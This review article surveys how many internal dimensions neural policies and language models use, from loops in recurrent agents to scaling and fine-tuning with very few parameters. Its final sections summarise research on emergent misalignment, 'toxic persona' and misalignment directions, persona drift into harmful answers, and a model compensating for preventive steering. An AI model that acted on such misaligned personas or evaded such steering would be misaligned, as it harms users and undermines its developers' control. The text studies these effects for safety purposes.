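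To check whether an incomplete recording would hide this effect, Singh and colleagues computed the ratio from random subsets of units, from 5% of the network to all of it, with 30 subsets of each size. The ratio rose with the number of units, as it does in brains, but the difference between group sizes was visible even in small subsets. This is good evidence that the comparison doesn't depend on recording every unit. However, they analysed only one agent, so the result doesn't show how much the ratio varies between policies. They selected that agent from 20 training runs, partly for how well its group foraged and partly because larger fish got more food, as in real groups.

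### Loops in recurrent policies

A much simpler shape appears when an agent repeats the same task. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies on mazes and on games from Procgen, a collection with procedurally generated levels. They used three kinds of recurrent network and two training methods, one that follows gradients and one that tries random changes to the weights. In the mazes, the agent sees only the nine squares around it. It attempts the same maze repeatedly, and its hidden state carries over between attempts, so it can remember what it learned.

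Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden state settled into a closed loop, which has an intrinsic dimension of one. This happened with every network, task and training method tested.

The loops were also stable. To measure this, Li and colleagues ran two almost identical copies of the agent and its environment and tracked the gap $\delta$ between them. The average rate at which the gap grows over $K$ steps is roughly

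$\lambda \approx \dfrac{1}{K} \ln \dfrac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}$.

For example, a rate of −0.01 would shrink the gap by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 steps. The measured rates were mostly negative for trained policies and positive for random networks. After a disturbance to the hidden state or the environment, the agent soon returned to its loop.

These loops arise from the policy and the environment together. After each reset, the agent takes the same route and receives the same sequence of observations. A network in which small differences shrink will settle into a repeating pattern if its inputs repeat. Li and colleagues argue that resets alone aren't enough, because the network's actions also have to reproduce the observations that drive it. They started from 100,000 random hidden states and replayed repeating observations. Only some of the resulting loops met this condition, all of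 them in trained networks.

So the intrinsic dimension of one describes an agent that has settled on one route through one maze. Different routes have different loops, which differ along many dimensions. Li and colleagues compared maps of the agents' routes with the centres of the corresponding loops, using canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each dataset, that rise and fall together. All ten pairs they examined had correlations above 0.7. In a random network that they forced to produce the same actions, the correlations fell sharply after the third pair. Anyone who watched an agent repeat one maze would see a single loop and could easily underestimate how many behaviours the network can produce.

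They also tested whether the shared directions matter for behaviour. They gave an agent the hidden state for the best route, but randomised every direction except those most closely correlated with behaviour. The agent typically settled on the route after about 50 steps, compared with about 250 for an agent that had to explore. Randomising only the behaviour-correlated directions removed the whole advantage. For these mazes, this is direct evidence about the policy itself that supports the second claim of the inference.

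### When low dimension is a failure

A loop can also mean that a recurrent network has stopped tracking its task. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The hidden state of a plain recurrent network fell into an oscillation that repeated about every four steps, in episodes of about 500 steps. That cycle is far too short to follow the phases of a descent, such as braking, levelling out and touching down.

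To measure the loss of information, they fitted a statistical model that assigned each moment of hidden activity to one of five recurring states, then compared these states with phases of the landing they had defined by hand. The states and phases shared almost no information in the plain network, but substantially more in a network whose units each only excite or only inhibit others, as neurons do. With the training settings used for this comparison, the plain agent scored about −6 and the other agent 45.

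The plain agent did better than random actions, which score about −200. Its actions depend on the current observation only through the hidden state, so the hidden state must still have held some information about the spacecraft. That information probably lay in directions with little variance, while the oscillation dominated both the activity and the five fitted states. If so, the directions with the most variance were the wrong ones for predicting the agent's actions. The oscillation is a failure of the policy's internals that the spacecraft's path alone might not reveal.

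Feature rank can also collapse during training. To measure the rank, Todorov and Sabatelli count how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of the sum of all of them. They call this effective rank, but it isn't the entropy-based count described earlier. A singular value is proportional to the square root of the variance along a direction, so weak directions count for more than they would in a measure based on variance. If two directions have variances of 100 and 1, the larger holds 99% of the variance but only 91% of the sum of the singular values, so the effective rank is 2.

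Earlier work had linked a collapse in rank to a loss of plasticity, the ability to go on learning. Plasticity matters in reinforcement learning because the agent meets new situations as its own policy changes. Todorov and Sabatelli saw such a collapse in the Atari game Phoenix when they let a wide projection change during training. Performance broke down and effective rank fell sharply at the same time, whereas both stayed high with a fixed projection of the same width. The timing doesn't show whether the fall in rank caused the breakdown or resulted from it.

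However, low effective rank was not always a bad sign. Agents without any projection learned well even though their effective rank was often far below the width of the layer. The number of directions in use can't distinguish healthy agents from failing ones either. An agent with a projection of width 8 may use all eight directions and perform well, while one with a 512-unit layer may still use 30 after losing most of its directions. A sharp fall in effective rank during training, together with falling reward, is better evidence of failure than a low value at the end.

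## How dimensionality changes with task and model size

If internal dimension grows with model size or task breadth, a behavioural summary that is long enough for one policy may be too short for a larger policy or one with a broader task. In Gao and colleagues' theory of brain recordings, dimension is limited by either the number of neurons or the complexity of the task, whichever is smaller, so it makes sense to look at size and task separately. But training a wider network differs from recording more neurons in one brain, because the wider network is a new policy and may use its units differently.

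### Intrinsic dimension in larger language models

Neighbour-based estimates barely change with the width of a language model. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer of six models. These are the highest values for each model:

| Model | Width | TwoNN | Levina and Bickel's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
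| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Within each family, the larger model is more than twice as wide, but its TwoNN estimate is only 2–7% higher. Levina and Bickel's estimator gives an increase of 10–17%. Mabrok used about 1,800 activity vectors per layer. Even if these were independent, the 95% interval for TwoNN would be about ±5%, so most of the TwoNN differences could be due to chance. Still, the larger model had the higher value in all three families, which is weak evidence that dimensionality grows slightly with model size.

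Other comparisons cover a wider range of sizes. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023) reports a dimensionality of around ten for OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, again slightly higher in the larger ones. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) covers seven Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its TwoNN estimates were also around ten and had no significant relation to model width.

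Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions and recorded the activity at the token where the model picks an answer. In 28 models of width 768 to 4,096, the dimensionality estimates mostly lay between 5 and 37. This range combines different layers, datasets and models, and it mainly shows that the estimates are far below the width. The estimates vary sevenfold, so they don't show that dimensionality is constant, though people sometimes cite them as further evidence that it is.

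### Is the constancy real?

Neighbour-based estimates are too low when the true dimension is high, so a ceiling in the method could make different models look alike. A hard ceiling at 20 is unlikely, since Joshi and colleagues obtained values well above 20 with the same family of estimators. The usual formulas for distances in a Gaussian cloud also imply that 1,800 points spread evenly through 1,000 dimensions would give a TwoNN estimate above 100, which is much too low but still well above 20.

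Language-model activity is not evenly spread, however, and this may matter more. Take two points drawn independently from a Gaussian cloud whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Their squared distance $r^2$ has a mean of $2\sum_i \lambda_i$ and a variance of $8\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, so

$\dfrac{\text{variance of } r^2}{(\text{mean of } r^2)^2} = \dfrac{2\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \dfrac{2}{PR}$.

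The participation ratio therefore determines how tightly the distances bunch together, and tighter bunching produces a higher neighbour estimate. Directions with little variance hardly affect the participation ratio, so a wider model could use thousands more of them and its TwoNN estimate might not change much. This is only a rough argument, because real activity isn't Gaussian and nearest neighbours come from the extreme end of the distribution of distances. But it is consistent with the close match that Schulte and Rügamer found between neighbour estimates and the spread of variance across linear directions.

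Part of the constancy may also come from the input texts, because researchers usually give every model the same ones. Osman and colleagues showed that the number of distinct final words in a sample changes what the estimator measures. The change happened at the same point in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

So the estimates probably do stay constant, but that doesn't establish that larger models use the same number of degrees of freedom. The eigenvalues are better evidence of how many they use.

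### Linear dimension in larger language models

Linear dimension can grow in proportion to model width or hardly at all, depending on the measure. Lee and colleagues found that, in the same Pythia models, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance rose in proportion to width, with a correlation above 0.99.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda removed the direction for the token the model was about to predict, then used a participation ratio to decide how many of the remaining high-variance directions to keep. For prompts that call for a one-word answer, the result was in single digits in every model, regardless of width. This constancy warrants some caution because the procedure keeps between 2 and 12 directions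 at this step, so the decomposition could not have included more.

Both results can be true of the same models. Suppose the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-1.2}$. If the number of directions rises from 768 to 3,072, the participation ratio rises only from about 13 to about 15, but the number of components needed for 99% of the variance rises from about 650 to about 2,450. An exponent of 1.2 is realistic, since *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) reports values of about 1.1 to 1.3 for Llama-type models.

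Jha and Reagen also ran a controlled test. Comparing published models of different sizes is messy because they differ in depth, data and training. Jha and Reagen instead trained small Llama-type models from scratch and varied only the width of the feed-forward layers, the part of each block that processes every token separately. Here are the results for the narrowest layers and for layers eight times as wide:

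| Model | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 11 → 46 | 112 → 975 |
| 130 million parameters | 14 → 53 | 135 → 1,257 |
| 250 million parameters | 20 → 80 | 221 → 1,777 |

Effective rank, which gives more weight to low-variance directions, grew about as fast as the width, while the participation ratio grew about half as much. Jha and Reagen conclude that extra width mostly adds directions with little variance, and that the dominant ones saturate early.

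The growth in the tail is well supported, but the early saturation isn't. In the smallest model, the participation ratio was 11 at six times the base width and 48 at seven times, which looks more like noise than a plateau. Jha and Reagen fitted a power law to each model and got participation-ratio exponents of 0.45 ± 0.78, 0.60 ± 0.41 and 0.41 ± 0.67. Two of these intervals include zero, and all three include or come very close to 1, the exponent for growth in proportion to width.

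A wider layer can have fewer effective dimensions. Jha and Reagen moved the normalisation step in the 250-million-parameter model to after each block, and widening the feed-forward layers then made training unstable. Most of the variance collapsed onto one or two directions, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 27 to over 1,400. Normalising the weights prevented this, and the wider models then did better than the narrow one.

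*When Less is More* (2026) studies language models that compress a long text into a short sequence of vectors. The effective rank of these vectors rose from 857 to 1,169 as the width of Qwen3 models went from 1,024 to 5,120, and from 975 to 1,194 as the width of Llama 3.2 models went from 2,048 to 8,192. It grew much more slowly than the effective rank in the feed-forward layers. The smallest Qwen3 model already used 84% of its available dimensions, so its width may have limited the rank. Something else must limit the rank in the largest models, possibly the compression task or the number of vectors in the sample.

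Larger models seem to have many more weak directions and perhaps a few more strong ones. A behavioural summary based on the strong directions might therefore need few additions to cover a larger model, but only if the weak directions don't affect that model's actions.

### Output dimension in larger models

A robot's output dimension depends on its joints and doesn't change when its network gets wider. Language models are different. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, and it computes the list of scores as

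$\ell = W h$,

where $h$ is the last hidden state and $W$ is the unembedding matrix. There may be over 100,000 scores, but they can vary along no more independent directions than $h$ has units. The limit on output dimension therefore rises with width until it reaches the size of the vocabulary.

How much of this limit a model uses depends on its training. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) measures the effective rank of $W$ in models of several sizes. Models with a higher rank generally predicted better, but there were many exceptions. Models trained on little text in large batches often had a high rank but performed poorly, while some 4-million-parameter models had a very low rank but performed well. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed that these low-rank models did much worse after quantization, which stores the weights with less precision.

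### More tasks and more varied inputs

Dimensionality need not grow as fast as the number of tasks. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 tasks from cognitive neuroscience and found groups of units that specialised in particular processes. In 2024, Driscoll and colleagues found that such networks reuse patterns of activity across tasks. For example, several tasks that required remembering an angle used the same ring of stable states. If this is typical, dimensionality should depend on how many different computations the tasks require, and a twenty-first task that needs only computations the network already performs might add almost no dimensions. This is an inference from the reuse of activity patterns, not a measurement of how dimensionality changes with the number of tasks.

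Lee and colleagues varied the inputs to a language model more precisely. They generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 slots, each filled from its own list of 50 words. In one dataset they chose all 12 words independently. In others they chose adjacent words together, in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three free choices per sentence. Every word was still equally common. They also shuffled the words of each sentence, which destroys its meaning but preserves the differences in complexity between datasets.

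In fully trained models, intrinsic dimension reflected the number of free choices in meaningful sentences. Linear dimension instead followed the superficial complexity of the text, measured by how small a standard compression program could make the file. A broader set of inputs can therefore raise both numbers, for different reasons. Intrinsic dimension is not a literal count of choices, though. Ordinary text from the Pile, a large training corpus, also gave estimates of around ten, and it surely involves more choices than a template with 12 slots.

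*Everyone Was Right* (2026) shows that width and task can limit each other in small networks that learn artificial languages. Some of the structure in these languages comes from interactions between individual items and the classes they belong to, and the experimenters varied how many directions the interactions required. Narrow networks lost the directions that didn't fit, while wider ones represented more of the interaction and reproduced the language far more accurately. Making the interaction more complex had no effect unless the network was wide enough to represent it. This is much like Gao and colleagues' limit for brain recordings.

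### Prediction horizon

Making a task broader can also lower the dimension. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) trained networks to predict an agent's position after a move. The agent starts at one of $S$ positions on a line and moves up to $A$ positions in either direction, so $A$ is the prediction horizon. The network receives the starting position and the move as arbitrary codes that don't indicate which positions are adjacent.

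With a short horizon, the activity in the last hidden layer had a high participation ratio and no obvious order. With a long enough horizon, the ratio dropped and the activity followed the order of the positions. The horizon needed for this change was proportional to $S$.

There are two ways to solve the task. A network can memorise the answer for every pair of position and move, or it can in effect add the move to the position. A longer horizon means more pairs to memorise, while adding stays just as simple. Training also favours solutions with few strong directions when the network is deep. To estimate the effect, Ratzon and Barak considered a circular track and derived a participation ratio for the best linear predictor, using singular values (the strengths of its directions) in place of eigenvalues:

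$PR = \dfrac{S^3}{(2A+1)(S^2 + 2AS + S - 4A^2 - 4A - 1)}$.

With 100 positions, this gives about 32 for a horizon of 1, 4.1 for a horizon of 10, and 1.6 for a horizon of 25. They couldn't prove the result for the straight line, but the numbers fell similarly there. Nonlinear networks and an image-generation task showed the same pattern.

Behavioural verification can miss large differences in dimensionality. A network that predicts long moves correctly also predicts short ones correctly, so on a test with only short moves, it would get the same perfect score as a network that memorised the short moves, even though one might have a participation ratio many times higher than the other.

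### Dimension along a chain of reasoning

Most of the language-model estimates above come from comparing different prompts. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, instead followed models as they wrote out solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They recorded the hidden state at each new token and used Levina and Bickel's estimator to measure the intrinsic dimension of these states. It dipped in the middle layers, where it usually peaks in comparisons across prompts.

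Zhang and colleagues think the middle layers turn specific words into compact, reusable rules. To test this, they gave the model sequences with the same pattern but different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". Activity for the two versions was most alike in the middle layers, and a classifier trained on one set of words could recognise the pattern in the other.

That is good evidence that the middle layers represent abstract patterns, but it doesn't establish that abstraction caused the dip. Successive states in one solution share most of their context, so a point's nearest neighbours may come from the same problem. The estimate would then describe how the state changes within a problem. Measuring how many dimensions a reasoning model uses would also require a comparison across prompts, to show how problems differ.

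Worked examples in the prompt can also reduce the estimate. Joshi and colleagues found that the dimension in the last layer generally fell as they added more of them. Lower values there correlated with higher accuracy, but the correlation disappeared when they looked only at models that did better than the baseline.

### From data dimension to scaling exponents

The dimension of the data may also determine how quickly a model improves with size. In 2020, Sharma and Kaplan proposed that a network's loss, the average error that training reduces, falls with the number of parameters $N$ as

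$L \propto N^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha \approx \dfrac{4}{d}$,

where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The argument is short. Suppose a network with $N$ parameters can divide the data surface into about $N$ small regions and fit a simple linear function in each. If each region has side $s$, covering a $d$-dimensional surface takes a number of regions proportional to $s^{-d}$, so $s \propto N^{-1/d}$. The error of a linear fit to a smooth function grows as $s^2$. The loss depends on the square of this error, so it grows as $s^4$, which is $N^{-4/d}$.

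With $d = 20$, the exponent is 0.2, and ten times as many parameters would cut the loss by 37%. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.076 for language models, which means a cut of 16% and implies a $d$ of about 53, more than twice Mabrok's TwoNN estimates. TwoNN tends to underestimate high dimensions, and activity in a hidden layer isn't the same thing as the data, so the mismatch doesn't refute the theory. But it makes the theory hard to test on language, since nobody knows the right value of $d$.

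Sharma and Kaplan's experiments, in which one network learned to imitate another, give the cleanest support because the researchers could control the dimension of the data. In 2024, Havrilla and Liao derived transformer power laws that also depend on the data's intrinsic dimension, and reported that these laws closely matched the results from language models they had trained.

*Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) reports a related pattern for longer inputs. As Llama-3.1-8B received more context, more principal components exceeded a fixed threshold, and the loss was roughly linear in the number that did. The $4/d$ rule concerns the number of parameters, so this result doesn't test it. Context length could also affect both the loss and the number of components without any direct link between them.

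Even if the rule is correct, it only predicts the average loss. Two models could lie on the same curve and fail in completely different situations. (It also says nothing about how many parameters one has to change to fine-tune a model, which is a parameter dimension.)

### More training

Effective dimension rises and falls during training, even though loss falls fairly steadily. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the effective rank of the last layer in OLMo and Pythia models. It collapsed early, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. The models' ability to reproduce short phrases from the training data peaked towards the end of the growth phase, while their answers to factual questions improved mostly during the later contraction. One OLMo model showed signs of further cycles.

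After pretraining, effective rank rose when developers trained a model on example answers or human preferences, and fell when they used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. That reinforcement learning also made the model's answers less varied.

Measured dimensionality depends on the probe set here too. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) describes a language model retrained on time series. The model's effective rank fell only moderately on time series but collapsed on text. Testing only on time series would have missed most of the change.

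The table below gives the direction of change for each kind of dimension and how good the evidence is. Linear dimension has two rows because the participation ratio and the counts that include the tail behave differently.

| Dimension | More units | Wider task | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: participation ratio | Flat or slowly up. Weak: wide error margins, small models. | Up or down; a longer prediction horizon lowers it. Good, but mostly from small networks. | No clear direction; can collapse if training is unstable. Weak. |
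| Linear: effective rank or 99% of variance | Up, sometimes in proportion to width. Strong. | Up with the superficial complexity of text. Moderate. | Down, up, then down in pretraining. Fairly strong. |
| Intrinsic: neighbour estimates | Nearly flat. Strong for the estimates, weak for the true dimension. | Up with more free choices in the input. Moderate. | Varies with layer and stage. Moderate. |
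| Output | Unchanged for robots; the limit rises with width in language models. Certain, from the architecture. | Up only if the task needs more independent actions. Certain, by definition. | The limit stays the same; use of it depends on training settings. Moderate. |

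## Steering behaviour with few parameters or directions

Most of the measurements so far describe trained policies without altering them. Interventions give more direct evidence for low-dimensional control, the claim that a few internal directions or parameters determine what a policy does. If changing 13 numbers makes a model with billions of weights much better at maths, those numbers matter, even if they account for little of the variance. Researchers have found that changing a few numbers, in either the parameters or the activity, can change behaviour a great deal.

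### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured parameter dimension by restricting how a network could learn. The network has $D$ weights with random starting values $\theta_0$. Instead of training all of them, they trained only $d$ numbers, $\theta_d$, and used a fixed random matrix $P$ to turn these into changes to every weight:

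$\theta = \theta_0 + P\,\theta_d$.

They raised $d$ until the network performed at least 90% as well as one trained in the ordinary way.

In their toy example, 1,000 weights are split into ten groups of 100, and the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten equations leave 990 directions free. A random subspace with $d = 10$ provides ten unknowns, which are almost always enough to solve the equations, while nine almost never are. Parameter dimension is therefore the number of constraints that the task places on the weights, and it can be small even if every weight has to change.

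A network with 199,210 weights needed a $d$ of about 750 to classify handwritten digits. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but $d$ by a factor of only 1.33. For control policies, $d$ was 4 for balancing a pendulum, 700 for a walking humanoid and 6,000 for playing the Atari game Pong from pixels. Memorising random labels for 50,000 digits took 190,000. (Todorov and Sabatelli's agents controlled a simulated human body with only eight features, but they trained all the weights that computed those features, so the two numbers don't conflict.)

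The value of $d$ depends heavily on the 90% threshold. When Li and colleagues required performance indistinguishable from ordinary training, $d$ varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as $D$. Rare failures could easily lie in the missing 10%. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the estimate also depends on the optimiser, and that deleting small weights and retraining the rest often reaches a low error with fewer parameters, so the values of $d$ are better read as upper bounds.

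Starting from a pretrained model lowers the count further. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used the same method with pretrained weights as $\theta_0$. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 parameters to learn to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, while the smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608. The number fell as pretraining went on, and larger models generally needed fewer parameters. The threshold was again 90% of the score from training all the weights. That is less demanding than it sounds on a yes/no task, because guessing gets at least half the answers right.

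### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this much further. They built on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. The rank of a LoRA update is the width of these thin matrices, and even at rank 1 a large model needs millions of parameters. Their version, TinyLoRA, adds to each matrix the change

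$\Delta W = U \Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^\top$.

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the strongest directions of $W$ (two in the main experiments), and each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share.

Training only 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% and 84%, respectively. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training does worse because written solutions contain many details that don't matter, and the training signal doesn't distinguish them from the ones that do. A reward for a correct answer carries at most one bit per attempt, which indicates whether the attempt succeeded.

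The 15-point gain depends heavily on the baseline. Another table in the paper puts the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, and a 13-parameter version trained on harder problems at 91.8%. If the test set-up alone can move the untrained model by 12 points, some of the headline gain may be the kind of improvement that a better prompt would also give. The averages over six maths tests are more informative, although the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from a different study:

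| Model | Untrained | 13–16 parameters | About 200–250 parameters | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave the larger model about two thirds of the improvement from full training, while training 16 gave the smaller model less than a third. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. All the tests were in maths, so it isn't yet known how well the result holds in other domains.

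### Reasoning chains and the size of the change

The count also depends on how one presents the task. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, kept the model and the GSM8K problems fixed and varied the worked solutions that the model learned to write. For each of 14 styles, they looked for the smallest LoRA update that reached a common accuracy on the training problems. Here are some results for Gemma-3 4B, with accuracy averaged over six sets of test problems:

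| Style of solution | Parameters needed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 7% |
| Short explanation with two irrelevant steps | 533 million | 26% |
| Short explanation | 3.9 million | 33% |
| Explanation by a larger model | 2.1 million | 42% |
| Program that a computer then runs | 1.5 million | 46% |

The first figure exceeds the model's own parameter count because LoRA stores each change as two matrices. A good explanation can make a longer output easier to learn by breaking the problem into steps that the model can nearly do already. Across the 14 styles, the rank correlation between a low parameter count and high accuracy was 0.93 for this model and 0.75 for the 1B version. Solution length was a much weaker predictor. When half of the larger model's explanations led to wrong answers, the parameter count rose from 2.1 million to 257 million.

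Explanations don't always help. On a group of tasks that included rotating a coloured cube and counting rectangles, giving only the answer took the fewest parameters and gave the best accuracy. A low parameter count still went with high accuracy on these tasks, though there were only four styles to compare.

These counts are in the millions, while Morris and colleagues' are in the tens. Prasad and colleagues used supervised training and ordinary LoRA, which can't reach counts nearly as low, so their numbers are loose upper bounds, useful mainly for ranking styles. Still, the same model and the same problems gave counts that differ by a factor of about 3,500, so "doing school maths" has no single parameter dimension.

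### Persona vectors

Steering can also act on activity and leave the weights alone. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a language model's activity that correspond to character traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method and apply it to OLMo-3-7B. They prompt the model to show a trait, such as being evil, and then to show the opposite. A second model discards responses that are incoherent or don't fit the prompt. The persona vector $v$ is the average activity at one layer over the first set of responses minus the average over the second. To steer, they add it back while the model writes:

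$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\dfrac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$,

where $\mu$ is the typical length of the activity vector at that layer. A strength of $c = 0.1$ pushes the activity by a tenth of its usual length.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these vectors still steered the finished model after it had been trained as an assistant. The assistant training therefore did not create the traits. Some traits were harder to steer than others, and steering towards humour barely worked in the base model even at the end of pretraining. *PERSONA* (2026) similarly reports that some traits, such as being self-interested, hardly respond even to strong steering. It also reports that some vectors overlap. The vector for "nervous" points partly towards "careless", so strengthening one trait also strengthens the other.

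Steering can also affect the quality of a model's work. In *Persona Matters* (2026), persona steering shifted the score of short exam answers by 0.172 on average in Qwen3-4B but only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B, where no effect was statistically significant. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added persona vectors during fine-tuning, which is meant to stop a model from acquiring a trait. Scores on a general-knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 points, but scores on safety tests sometimes moved far more than the trait did. These were single runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Even so, an evaluator who checked only general knowledge and the target trait would have missed the largest change.

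### The assistant axis

A persona vector describes one trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to map the whole range of characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five phrasings of the instructions. They averaged the activity for each role and ran PCA on the averages. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model.

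This low number comes from averages over up to 1,200 responses, and averaging removes most of the variation in what the responses are about. (Averaging the steps of walking monkeys had a similar effect.) In ordinary conversations, the components of this persona space explained only 19–34% of the variance in activity.

The first component was very similar in all three models. Roles like reviewer and analyst lie at one end, near the default character, the helpful assistant, and roles like bard and ghost lie at the other. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the model's average activity when it plays the default character minus its average activity over the other roles. When they steered the models away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be someone else. Qwen, for instance, invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical,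 theatrical prose.

Models also move along the axis without steering. They stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding, but drifted away in philosophical discussions about AI and in conversations with emotionally distressed users. Drift correlated with harmful answers to a later question (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), so position on the axis accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. A demon persona gives more harmful answers than an angel persona, although both are about equally far from the assistant.

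To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues limit how far activity can move along the axis:

$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$.

Here $v$ is the axis and $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the position of the activation $h$ along it. If the position is 3 and the lower limit $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds $2v$ to bring it up to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Applied at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to play a character who would help with harmful requests, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

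A 60% cut in harmful responses is a large effect for one direction per layer. This figure is probably a little optimistic, because the layers and the limit were chosen using the same kinds of test. Without the limit, these prompts produced harmful responses 65–88% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the responses harmful.

### A direction behind broad misbehaviour

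Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature as the most effective one for steering a model towards such behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that in 2025 Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and suppressed the misbehaviour across models.

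Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, computed a misalignment direction in the Qwen2.5 family by subtracting the average activity for well-behaved responses from the average for misaligned ones. When they added it to another model that shared only its pretraining with the first, about 2.8% of responses were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned responses from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction made no difference.

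The direction therefore has a causal effect, but the effect was small in the transplant, and removing the direction left half of the misbehaviour. Other studies found larger effects. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open models and got misalignment rates of up to 62%. They could also bring misaligned models back to nearly normal rates. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with the same heads' output from before fine-tuning. This reduced misaligned responses from 51% to 12.5% in a model trained on risky financial advice, though they tested only nine prompts.

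"Shared direction" is also a bit too strong, because each training set seems to have mostly its own direction, with a small common part. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from four training sets using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They first rescaled activity so that a few high-variance directions couldn't make everything look alike. The cosines between training sets ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, whereas repeated training on the same insecure code gave 0.75 to 0.84.

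Surprisingly, when Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7B model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, its rate of misbehaviour in tests without the push rose from 24% to 50%. The model had apparently learned to compensate for the push. The increase occurred in all three training runs, and pushing along random directions didn't cause it.

### A dial and its stations

A few parameters may be enough to steer a pretrained model because they only have to select among complex behaviours it has already learned. The size of the 13-parameter update is good evidence for this. At 16 bits per parameter, the update holds 208 bits, as much as 26 characters of plain text. That isn't enough to teach a model arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the base model. Morris and colleagues suggest that only the style of the answers has to change, for example by becoming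 longer. They didn't test this directly, but training a network on something it hasn't already learned takes far more parameters, as the 190,000 needed for random labels illustrate.

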